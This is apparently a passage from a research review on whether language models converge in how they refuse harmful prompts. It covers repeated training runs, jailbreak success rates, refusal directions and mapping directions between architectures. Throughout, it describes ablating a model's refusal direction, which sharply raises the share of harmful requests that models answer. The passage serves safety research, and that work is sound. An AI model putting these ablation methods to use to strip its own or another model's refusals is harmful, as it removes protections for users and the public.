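If a developer repeats pretraining with the same data and the same choices, every explanation predicts that the two models will refuse similar prompts. A difference between the runs is therefore more informative than a match. If two runs share the same text, safety examples, teacher and template but refuse different prompts, those shared causes don't fully determine what a model refuses.

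Training models on a new corpus is a weaker test than it seems, because web samples with no pages in common still cover much the same harms. If shared text explains the similarity between refusal mechanisms, that similarity should therefore fall only modestly. Researchers could easily mistake a modest fall for the absence of any fall, which general convergence predicts.

Changing the safety data may leave some of its sources in place. If the new dataset contains replies from the same GPT models as the old one, that shared teacher would still make behaviour similar. The prompts can also overlap. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the original mix included WildGuardMix and the replacement included HH-RLHF, which share some prompts.

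The architecture column does little to distinguish the explanations, because they all predict that refusal mechanisms will stay similar when the architecture changes. Finding similar mechanisms in two different architectures would be evidence against the idea that refusal depends on attention heads. Changing the architecture would also remove most of the hidden transfer between teacher and student, but such transfer could only explain similar geometry in closely related models.

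The repetition explanation predicts that a few directions control refusal in both models even if one developer's refusals all start with "I" and another's all start with "Sorry". It predicts that the refusal mechanisms differ in form only if one model's refusals start in many different ways.

Comparing models that share no training text or teacher models would best separate common causes from convergence, but only at some levels of similarity. If a few directions still controlled refusal in each model, similar templates or repetitive refusals could explain it. Finding that the models represent harm with similar geometry would be better evidence for general convergence, though Gröger and colleagues' weaker version of the convergence hypothesis doesn't predict that similarity.

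The table omits the layer at which a model determines whether to refuse, because none of these explanations predicts it. If two models did this at the same depth, that would need a separate explanation, perhaps that they have the same number of layers.

### Similarity produced by measurement

Some of the similarity may come from how researchers look for it. They often use the same prompts and the same averaging method, which can only give one direction per layer and position, so part of the evidence for a *single* refusal direction comes from the method. But measurement can't explain all of the similarity in form, because if ablating a direction makes a model stop refusing and ablating a random one doesn't, the model depends on the first direction to refuse.

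The prompts can also make models appear to use the same input. Harmful test requests often differ from harmless ones in wording as well as harm, so any model that represents the difference in wording will yield a "harm" direction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* relates such cases to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs when someone sees either a dog or a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents dogs. Likewise, a direction that responds to both dangerous requests and alarming vocabulary could represent either, and finding it in ten models doesn't show which.

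Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, controlled for wording by using harmful and harmless prompts with matching sentence structure and similar words. They scored classifiers by how often a random harmful prompt ranked above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54, while one that used activations from Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, scored 0.99. Wording alone therefore doesn't explain why that model's activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But they extracted their refusal directions by comparing AdvBench's harmful requests with Alpaca's ordinary instructions, which are less closely matched.

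#### Why flexible maps always find a match

A flexible enough map between two models can make their refusal directions match even if the models have nothing in common. Let the columns of $A$ and $B$ be the two models' activations for the same prompts. If there are no more prompts than dimensions and the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, some matrix $W$ satisfies $WA = B$ exactly. Each refusal direction is the same weighted sum of its model's columns, with weight $1/|H|$ for each harmful prompt and $-1/|S|$ for each harmless one. If $c$ is the list of these weights, then

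$$W r_A = WAc = Bc = r_B$$

Suppose model A represents one harmful prompt as (1, 0) and one harmless prompt as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (5, 2) and (1, 7). The matrix whose columns are B's two points maps A's points onto B's. It also maps A's refusal direction, (1, −1), onto B's, (4, −5). This would work for any numbers in B, even random ones. A perfect match is also always possible with 256 prompts and activations of several thousand entries, as in many of these experiments.

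Bosco and Srinivasan therefore allowed only a rotation when they tested whether two models share a representation. As a control, they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, pairing the first model's activation for one prompt with the second model's activation for a different prompt. The score of a harm classifier transferred between the models fell from 1.00 to 0.33. Another useful control would be to shuffle the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts separately. If the classifier still worked, the match would depend on the difference between the two groups, not on a similar arrangement of individual requests.

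The problem is worse for nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. They also tested language models with random weights on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something. After swapping parts of the models' internal states between sentences, they compared the models' answers with those of an algorithm that solves the task. With a flexible enough map, the answers agreed 100% of the time, although the models had learned nothing. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map required can itself be evidence.

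If the measurement method itself produced the similarity, it would do so in every column of the table, so none of the training changes would reveal the problem. To detect it, researchers have to change the measurement instead, using different prompts, mismatched pairs, random directions or untrained networks.

### Which transformations count as "the same"

In September 2026, Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argued that a claim about representations is incomplete unless it specifies which transformations leave a representation "the same". They distinguish three sets of transformations, each of which includes the one before:

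- Isometries turn, reflect or shift the space, and preserve all distances.
- Similarities can also enlarge or shrink the whole space evenly, and preserve angles but not distances.
- Affine maps can also stretch some directions more than others, and preserve straight lines but not angles.

Whether two models count as having converged can depend on which transformations the comparison allows. If it allows any invertible linear map and uses no more prompts than there are dimensions, nearly any two models count as the same. If it allows only isometries, models with different widths, vocabularies and training objectives will almost never match. Yao and colleagues note that most tests of the Platonic hypothesis come closest to allowing similarity transformations, but that this follows from the choice of measure, not from the hypothesis. They conclude that nobody can judge whether the hypothesis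 is true until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which transformations they allow.

The same ambiguity affects the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues both added the direction to activations and ablated it. The effect of adding it depends on its length, while the effect of ablating it depends only on the line it lies along. Two models' refusal directions could therefore lie along the same line after a rotation but differ tenfold in length. They would match for ablation but not for addition, and cosine similarity would miss the difference because it ignores length.

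Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that model whatever other descriptions are possible. But they reply that researchers must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before drawing wider conclusions from it. This seems a reasonable standard for claims about matching refusal directions. It matters less for the other four levels, because researchers can measure form, input, timing and behaviour in each model without mapping one model's space onto another's.

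### Models with separate ancestry

A decisive comparison would need a chat model that shares no training text or teacher model with the others and learned to refuse from examples written by people. No published study appears to have examined the refusal mechanism in such a model.

The closest candidates are "vintage" models, trained only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe modern models as "all closely related to one another" because they were trained on the web, directly or through other models' outputs. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. The filter missed some later text, so talkie also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

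The chat version of talkie was trained partly with modern models. Levine and colleagues first trained it on instructions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies during preference training, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback gave it some modern habits. If this version refused requests the way modern models do, Claude's influence could be the reason.

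*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has about seven billion parameters and was trained on text up to 1913. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a smaller model, *TimeCapsule*, on texts from 1800 to 1875, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a vintage model for Classical Chinese. Research on these models has mostly covered how well they predict text, what they know and what they write. Models trained only on openly licensed text would be a weaker test, because much of that text is modern and describes the same world as the rest of the web.

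Researchers could build a better test from talkie's base model. Its developers also trained a twin on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers this twin for controlled comparisons. Giving both base models the same human-written refusals would isolate the effect of pretraining text. Giving each model refusals from a different group of writers, who had seen neither the other group's work nor a chatbot's, would remove most of the remaining common causes. The separation would still be imperfect, because the modern web contains many old books and the two sets of text come from related cultures. The test requests would also have to concern harms that people wrote about before 1931, such as poisoning and forgery, since talkie has little basis for recognising computer hacking as harmful.

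## Repeating a training run on the same data

Researchers can pretrain a model twice on the same text and give both copies the same safety training, rather than compare models with separate ancestry. If the two copies refuse different prompts, the cause must be chance differences between the training runs.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 with 150 small chat models from 75 complete pretraining runs. Lu and colleagues had varied only the last stretch of a single run.

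### Three runs on each of 25 corpora

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) had already pretrained the base models for *DataDecide*, a study of how developers should choose training text. They used 25 corpora. At the largest model size, one billion parameters, they completed three runs on each corpus, with 100 billion tokens per run. Runs on the same corpus differ in their seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the text.

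Repeated training runs on the same data produce models that score similarly on ordinary tests. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 2 percentage points. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, also found language modelling largely stable from run to run.

Chang and colleagues put each of the 75 base models through Ai2's Tülu 3 post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models. Each chat model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, 20 times each, giving about 9.6 million replies. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent replies that were not refusals.

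### Correcting for sampling noise

With only 20 replies per prompt, two identical models would not have identical rates. If a model's true non-refusal rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. This noise lowers the correlation between any two models. Chang and colleagues removed its effect with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

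$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

Here $r$ is the measured correlation between models A and B, and $\rho$ is a model's reliability, the correlation we would expect between its rates and those from a second measurement of the same model. To estimate $\rho$, they split each model's replies into two halves and calculated the correlation $h$ between the halves. The reliability of the full set is then $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.90 between halves gives a reliability of 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95.

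For one corpus they made twelve models, with four post-training orders for each of the three runs. The models' reliabilities were about 0.945. Two models from the same run had an average raw correlation of 0.930, which becomes 0.984 when divided by 0.945. Two models from different runs had a raw correlation of 0.767, which becomes 0.81 after the same division.

As a check, the same twelve models were post-trained again with the examples in the same order. The only change was how the computation was divided among processors. On average, each repeat had a raw correlation of 0.945 with its original and a corrected correlation of 0.9999. The corrected figure therefore comes very close to 1 when two models are practically the same.

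### Which prompts a model refuses

The table gives the average corrected correlations for all 25 corpora. The same models also answered direct harmful requests and harmless ones.

| Prompts | Same run | Same corpus, different runs | Different corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Direct harmful | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Harmless | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.844 |

On adversarial prompts, a new run on the same text lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in every corpus. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.966 to 0.994 within one run, and from 0.716 to 0.857 between different runs on one corpus. A model's rates identified its run among all 75 every time, but they identified the corpus of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases, where chance would give two.

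On harmless prompts, the correlation between runs was only 0.867, even though these models had exactly the same safety data. Imperfect overlap between two companies' false refusals is therefore weak evidence that their safety data differ.

The choice of corpus had a small effect partly because the corpora are similar. Four are versions of Dolma with one or two kinds of text removed, and three are mixtures of Dolma and another corpus. A more unusual corpus, which contained only the top 3% of documents by a classifier for educational content, had a larger effect. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models trained on other corpora, compared with 0.794 with each other.

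The C4 corpus also allows a small test of whether chatbot text on the web makes models refuse alike, because it comes from an April 2019 crawl, more than three years before ChatGPT. Models trained on C4 had an average correlation of 0.786 with models trained on the other corpora, about the same as the overall average of 0.779. Web text from the chatbot era evidently isn't necessary for that level of agreement, at least after identical post-training. However, the other corpora probably contain little chatbot text too, so the comparison can't show what a corpus full of it would do.

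#### How often a model fails

Two models' non-refusal rates would have a correlation of 1 even if one model's rate were 10 points higher on every prompt, so Chang and colleagues analysed average non-refusal rates separately. The corpus explained 49% of the variance in these averages, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of post-training examples 19%. Pretraining text seems to matter more for how often a model fails to refuse than for which prompts it fails on.

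The 49% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. With another classifier as the judge, the corpus explained 23% and the run 49%. Even with the main judge, comparing two corpora using one model from each gave a different order from the six-model averages 23% of the time.

#### How far to trust the judge

WildGuard often mislabels refusals of adversarial prompts as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and counted about 30% of replies as non-refusals, while WildGuard counted 55%. It missed very few real non-refusals, so nearly all its errors were refusals labelled as compliance.

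Errors of this kind could exaggerate the main result. Two models from one run write very similar replies, so the classifier is likely to make the same mistake on both, which would raise their correlation. To check, the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models without seeing which model wrote them. By their labels, the raw correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard's labels for the same replies gave a gap of 0.203. The gap is real in these four models, but it could be much smaller than the main result suggests. On the full set of models, the second classifier gave a gap of 0.145 instead of 0.173.

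#### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

If capable models converge, separate runs should agree more as models grow. On the one corpus that Chang and colleagues tested at three sizes, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. With the second classifier, however, the gap was smaller at 150 million (0.112) than at one billion (0.147). The smallest models also failed to refuse 78% of prompts on average, which leaves less variation to compare.

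These models are too small to settle the question. Repeating the experiment with larger ones would take a lot of compute, since a single seven-billion-parameter run in an earlier project took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

### What makes two runs differ

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed explains the differences between training runs. They pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, so all three runs had identical starting weights and read the same text in the same order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only 0.03 above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same corpus and far below the 0.985 for models from one run. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

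The remaining difference between same-seed runs comes from hardware and software. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. In short test runs, the weights of two same-seed copies differed by a few parts per million after one training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the first repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

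Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this sensitivity under tighter control. They made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one slightly, and then trained both identically, with no random differences. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions. In one test, they blended the two finished networks' weights in varying proportions. The blends had higher error than the networks themselves, which is a sign that the copies had settled in separate low-error regions.

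The effect faded quickly as training went on, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. This probably explains why the order of post-training examples matters so little for refusal. Post-training starts from a network that is already stable enough that small disturbances no longer change where training ends up. Kwok and colleagues also found exceptions, including language models that became less stable with more pretraining.

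Chang and colleagues also separated the two things that a seed controls, the starting weights and the order of the text. The correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 between runs that shared only the text order, and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. Neither factor alone seems to determine which prompts a model will refuse.

### A second set of safety data

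All these models had learned to refuse from the same examples, so the gap between runs might have been specific to those examples. Chang and colleagues took three base models trained on one corpus and replaced the 110,800 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, including BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The gap between models from one run and models from different runs barely changed, from 0.175 with the old data to 0.178 with the new. The models also refused the same number of harmful prompts as before.

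The gap is therefore not specific to Tülu 3's safety data. This does not show that safety data has no influence on which prompts a model refuses, because each of those two figures compares models that share their safety data. Measuring that influence would require correlating models with the same base model but different safety data. The replacement was also incomplete, because preference training stayed the same and more than 14,000 of its pairs reuse a safety prompt from the original fine-tuning data word for word.

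### Why 0.78 is still a high correlation

The title of the study emphasises difference, yet models from different corpora agree on most prompts. A simple model of the rates puts the two findings together. Write a model's non-refusal rate on a prompt, without sampling noise, as a sum of four independent parts:

$$v = a + c + u + e$$

The part $a$ is common to all 150 models, $c$ depends on the corpus, $u$ on the pretraining run, and $e$ on the order of post-training examples. If the parts vary equally in every model, the correlation between two models is the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Models from different corpora share only $a$, models from different runs on one corpus share $a$ and $c$, and models from one run share everything but $e$. Subtracting one correlation from the next gives each part's share:

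| Part | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 0.779 | 78% |
| Corpus | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17% |
| Order of post-training examples | 1 − 0.984 | 2% |

So nearly four-fifths of the variation between prompts is common to every model. Part of that is difficulty, since some requests are easy for any model to recognise and some prompts get past nearly all of them. In 1,212 of the adversarial prompts, each of 300 requests appears in one or more of 91 framings. Chang and colleagues estimated the average effect of every request and every framing in each model and subtracted both, leaving the effect of a particular request in a particular framing. The correlation for this remaining effect was 0.946 within a run, 0.421 between runs on one corpus and 0.365 between corpora. The general difficulty of prompts is therefore much more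 consistent across models than the effects of specific combinations.

Disagreements between runs are also mostly matters of degree. A prompt got past one model at least 90% of the time but another at most 10% of the time in only about 0.2% of cases for different runs on one corpus and 0.4% for different corpora.

We can't tell from the common part which explanation for convergence is right, because the 150 models share much more than overlapping web text. They have the same architecture, post-training recipe, chat template and safety examples, and GPT-3.5 wrote many of the refusals in those examples. Any general convergence would also be included in the same 78%.

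Comparing these models with Ai2's own OLMo 2 1B gives some idea of how much their agreement depends on their common design. Ai2 post-trained OLMo 2 1B with nearly the same recipe, and most of its pretraining mix is the corpus that Chang and colleagues used for their detailed tests. But its average correlation with the models they trained on that corpus was 0.671, well below the 0.81 between runs in their own set. Agreement between different companies' models could easily be even lower.

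### Refusal directions in different runs

Models from separate runs might refuse different prompts because their refusal mechanisms differ. To test this, Chang and colleagues examined the twelve models trained on one corpus.

The mechanism took the same form in all twelve models. Ablating a model's own refusal direction raised its non-refusal rate on direct harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. The most effective directions came from similar depths, about 55–70% of the way through the network. This is some evidence of similar timing, though the search excluded the last quarter of the layers.

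Directions from different runs look unrelated when compared directly. At one fixed layer and position, directions from the same run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those from different runs averaged −0.021. The high value within a run makes sense because post-training starts from a single base model and barely changes its coordinates.

The next test was to ablate another run's direction instead of the model's own, with and without a rotation. Chang and colleagues expressed the result as a share of the native effect:

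$$T = \frac{v_{\text{borrowed}} - v_0}{v_{\text{own}} - v_0}$$

Here $v_0$ is the unmodified model's non-refusal rate, and the other two are its rates after ablating either the borrowed direction or its own. If ablating the model's own direction raises the rate from 26% to 94%, and ablating a borrowed one raises it to 87%, $T$ is 61/68, or 0.90.

| Ablated direction | Average share of native effect |
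|---|---|
| From the same run, not rotated | 1.01 |
| From another run, not rotated | 0.00 |
| From another run, rotated | 0.90 |
| From another run, with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.04 |

In 11 of the 12 models, the rotated direction had at least half the native effect and clearly outperformed the mismatched control. In the remaining model, it had 0.43 of the native effect. When the researchers rescaled the activations before fitting the rotation, a different model missed the same standard, so the failures probably come from the fit rather than from an unusual mechanism in either model.

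The control, a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts, has just as many free parameters but almost no effect, so the result depends on the two models representing the same prompts in corresponding ways.

The twelve models come from only three pretraining runs, though, so they are closer to three independent tests than twelve. The rotation also depends heavily on chat-template tokens. And a rotated direction can have a large effect without closely matching any of the model's own candidate directions. In three models, rotated directions whose best cosine with those candidates was about 0.5 had 90% to 120% of the native effect. That could happen because the native effect is already near the maximum, which a roughly aligned direction can also reach. But in three other models, rotated directions with cosines above 0.9 had only 59% to 79% of the native effect, and a limit on the effect's size can't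 explain that shortfall. The transfer therefore doesn't show that both runs use the same direction.

### The same rotation in other features

The need for a rotation extends beyond refusal. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann compared nine runs of the base model Pythia-70m, trained on the same data with different random seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run's activations, used it to reconstruct another run's activations, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The score was negative at most layers without a rotation, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after a single rotation.

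McCann also tested whether the rotations themselves had any pattern. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance from no rotation at all is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero in high dimensions, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 512$, this gives 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of the rotations also matched those of random ones. The near-zero raw cosines between runs are therefore not evidence that the mechanisms differ.

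High explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a much smaller network that McCann studied alongside Pythia, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations. It did only slightly better on rotated activations from another run, at 97.6% to 99.0%. Much of the explained variance may therefore come from matching the average and covariance of the activations. A stricter test is whether individual features become active on the same text. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the features do match, but far from completely.

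McCann's unrotated sentiment directions disturbed the outputs of other Pythia runs, but the unrotated refusal directions that Chang and colleagues tested had almost no effect. The kind of intervention probably explains the difference. Adding a large vector in an arbitrary direction can disrupt a network, whereas ablating one arbitrary direction out of many removes very little.

### How geometry can match while behaviour differs

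A refusal direction is a difference between two averages, and it doesn't determine where any particular prompt lies. Suppose that, after a rotation, plainly harmful requests average 5 along the refusal direction in both models, harmless ones average 1, and each model refuses anything above 3. One borderline prompt lies at 3.4 in model A and 2.7 in model B. Another lies at 2.8 in A and 3.3 in B. Model A refuses only the first prompt and model B only the second, even though their refusal directions match exactly and ablating the direction would stop both from refusing.

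Averaging hides such differences. If prompts deviate independently, the mean of 256 prompts deviates only about a sixteenth as much as a typical prompt. Two runs can therefore produce nearly the same direction while placing individual prompts quite differently.

Chang and colleagues tested this account by changing where prompts lie. They took a model M and a model O from another run, and for each prompt they shifted M's activations along M's own refusal direction until the prompt's relative position matched its position in O. Only one number per prompt passed from O to M. They then measured how much of the behavioural difference between runs had disappeared:

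$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_2) - r(M, O)}$$

Here $M'$ is the modified model, and $M_2$ is another model from the same run as M. A closure of 0 means the shift made no difference, and a closure of 1 means M agrees with O as well as it agrees with a model from its own run.

In the first three pairs of models, the correlation between the runs rose from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90. The average closure over twelve pairings of the three runs was 0.49. When the researchers assigned O's positions to the wrong prompts, the shift made the models less alike, with a closure of −1.23. M's average non-refusal rate changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. About half of the difference in which prompts the two runs refuse is therefore associated with a single number per prompt, the position along the refusal direction. The other half could involve further refusal directions, like those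 in Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, or processing in other layers.

To find out whether the runs place prompts differently because they detect harm differently, Chang and colleagues extracted a harm direction at the last token of each request, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harm signal. At first the runs seemed to agree almost perfectly. In 21 of the 25 corpora, prompts' positions along this direction had a correlation of about 0.99 between runs.

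That agreement came mostly from how the prompts ended. Of the harmful requests used to extract the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, most of which presumably ended in punctuation. In 71 of the 75 runs, the final token alone explained at least 97% of the variation along the supposed harm direction. Among prompts with the same final token, the correlation between runs fell from 0.99 to 0.74, about the same as the correlation for the refusal direction. Separate runs may therefore differ as much in how they represent harm as in how they decide to refuse.

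## Comparing model families and architectures

Chang and colleagues compared models with the same architecture, template and safety training. Models from different companies have less in common, and some don't move information between tokens in the same way. Two studies of such models from September 2026 seem to conflict. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that very different architectures share one representation of refusal, while Reblitz-Richardson finds that refusal depends on different information in different model families.

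### Models without attention

Most of the chat models discussed so far are transformers, in which attention lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. Bosco and Srinivasan's main test model comes from *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) and has no attention. It is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, the state, and updates it at every token:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t$$

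Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $h_t$ is the state. Training fixes $A$, while the step size $\Delta_t$ and the matrix $B_t$ depend on the input. If the state is a single number and $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state, and a step size of 2 keeps about 14%. The step size therefore controls how quickly new input replaces old.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested RWKV-6, a recurrent model with a different update rule, and Zamba2, a hybrid with both state-space and attention layers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were the main transformers.

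On prompts with matched wording, a classifier that used only Falcon-Mamba's step sizes scored 0.95 at detecting harmful prompts, close to the 0.99 for one that used the output of a whole block. But when Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step sizes with a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 test prompts, up from 22. Evidently, a classifier can detect harm from the step sizes even though refusal doesn't need them.

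A model can also represent harm without having a working refusal mechanism. In Codestral-Mamba, a state-space model for writing code, a classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, yet the model rarely refused anything. Strengthening the model's refusal direction garbled its replies before producing any refusals. These results are consistent with the idea that pretraining creates the harm representation and safety training links it to refusal.

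### Carrying a harm detector from Llama to Falcon-Mamba

To compare architectures, Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through two models and fitted a map from one activation space to the other. They first tried a flexible linear map, but it was so biased towards the target model's own refusal direction that even a random direction from the source model could have a cosine of 0.515 with it after mapping. A high cosine after such a map is therefore weak evidence that the models share anything. For their main test, they allowed only a rotation.

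A harm classifier trained on Llama's activations and rotated into Falcon-Mamba's space scored 1.00 on prompts with matched wording, the same as a classifier trained directly on Falcon-Mamba. Perfect scores can hide differences, so the researchers also left out one of eight prompt categories at a time, fitted everything on the other seven, and tested on the missing one. On discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own classifier scored 0.78 and the rotated Llama classifier scored 0.75. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, the Llama classifier scored only 0.33.

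Bosco and Srinivasan then tested whether the carried direction affects refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, as judged by a separate classifier. They applied the same rotation to the random directions and removed any component along the target's refusal direction.

| Target model | Source model | No intervention | Carried direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
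|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, ablating the carried direction had about the same effect as ablating the model's own, which gave 41.5%. The result for RWKV-6 is weaker, because a random direction alone made the model answer 32.3% of harmful requests, though the gap between that and 54.7% is still larger than sampling error would explain. In Zamba2, the effect came mostly from the state-space layers, and the result for the attention layers was inconclusive. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained version, so nobody can yet check whether these results hold for another.

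In every successful test with a rotation, the direction came from a transformer. When a rotation was used to transfer a direction from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, ablating it produced mostly incoherent text, and Bosco and Srinivasan did not count the result as evidence. With the flexible map, the transfer worked both ways.

#### How much the rotation shows

These results are less decisive than they look, because a rotation fitted to harmful and harmless prompts will tend to line up the two refusal directions whatever else the models have in common. Suppose the centred activations for prompt $i$ are

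$$a_i = y_i\,a + \varepsilon_i, \qquad b_i = y_i\,b + \delta_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The vectors $a$ and $b$ point along the two models' refusal directions, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\delta_i$ contain everything else about the prompt. If the two models represent everything else in unrelated ways, then over $n$ prompts

$$\sum_i b_i a_i^\top \approx n\,b\,a^\top$$

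The best rotation depends only on this sum, so it rotates $a$ onto the line of $b$. The two refusal directions therefore match, even though the models have in common only which prompts they classify as harmful.

The mismatched control doesn't rule out the possibility that the models share only a distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. Pairing prompts at random matches some harmful prompts with harmless ones, which removes that shared distinction from the comparison. Shuffling prompts separately within the harmful and harmless groups would preserve it.

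The carried classifier does well and badly on the same categories as the target's own classifier. Bosco and Srinivasan argue from this that it must reflect more than the target's own refusal direction, but a classifier that lay along that direction would show the same pattern. The ablation results have the same weakness, because the carried directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and ablating either was bound to have much the same effect.

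Before fitting the rotation, Bosco and Srinivasan rescaled every dimension to have the same variance. Without that step, the directions carried over from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and ablating them hardly changed refusal. Each model's scales are computed from that model alone, so rescaling can't tailor one model to the other. But it stretches some dimensions more than others, so a rotation aligns the two spaces only after each has changed shape.

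A less prominent experiment gives better evidence that the models share more than a division into two groups. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts either to compute a harm direction directly in Falcon-Mamba or to fit a map that transferred Llama's direction, which came from many more examples. The transferred direction did better at every sample size on a category of harm that neither method had seen. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 74.2% of harmful ones, compared with 62.8% for the direct method. If the map had only located Falcon-Mamba's own direction, it could hardly have beaten a direction computed from the same few prompts, so Llama's direction must have contained information about other kinds of harm that was also useful in Falcon-Mamba.

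This is evidence that different architectures represent harm with similar geometry. It is weaker evidence about the decision to refuse, because the experiment measured only how well a direction detects harm.

### What refusal depends on in four models

Reblitz-Richardson examined the decision more directly, using patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on two closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about keeping honest accounts, then reruns one of them with some of its activations replaced by the corresponding activations from the other. If the refusal signal at the decision token changes, the replaced activations must affect it, because everything else in the run is the same.

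The replacement can be limited to certain directions. If $x$ and $y$ are the two requests' activations, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, the patched activation is

$$x' = x + P(y - x)$$

Transfer is the change in the refusal signal from a partial replacement divided by the change from a full replacement. In the first 23 pairs for Olmo 3 7B, a full replacement changed the signal by 0.0833, and replacing only the part along a harm direction changed it by 0.0261, a transfer of 0.31. For three random directions, the change was 0.0005.

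To measure how much of the effect comes from moral content in general, Reblitz-Richardson then used up to 16 directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. For comparison, the study also measured a moral judgment signal, which reflects whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of something. If the model uses a direction for judgment, the information in that direction is also available for refusal.

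| Model and layer | Refusal, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction only | Judgment, moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | not reported | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 14 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

In Olmo 3 at layer 16, adding more moral directions kept increasing transfer for judgment, but transfer for refusal levelled off after three. The harm direction alone had at least as much effect on refusal as all 16 moral directions. Its effect can be larger because it lies partly outside the space they span. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harm and does not depend on most of the moral content that the model uses for judgment.

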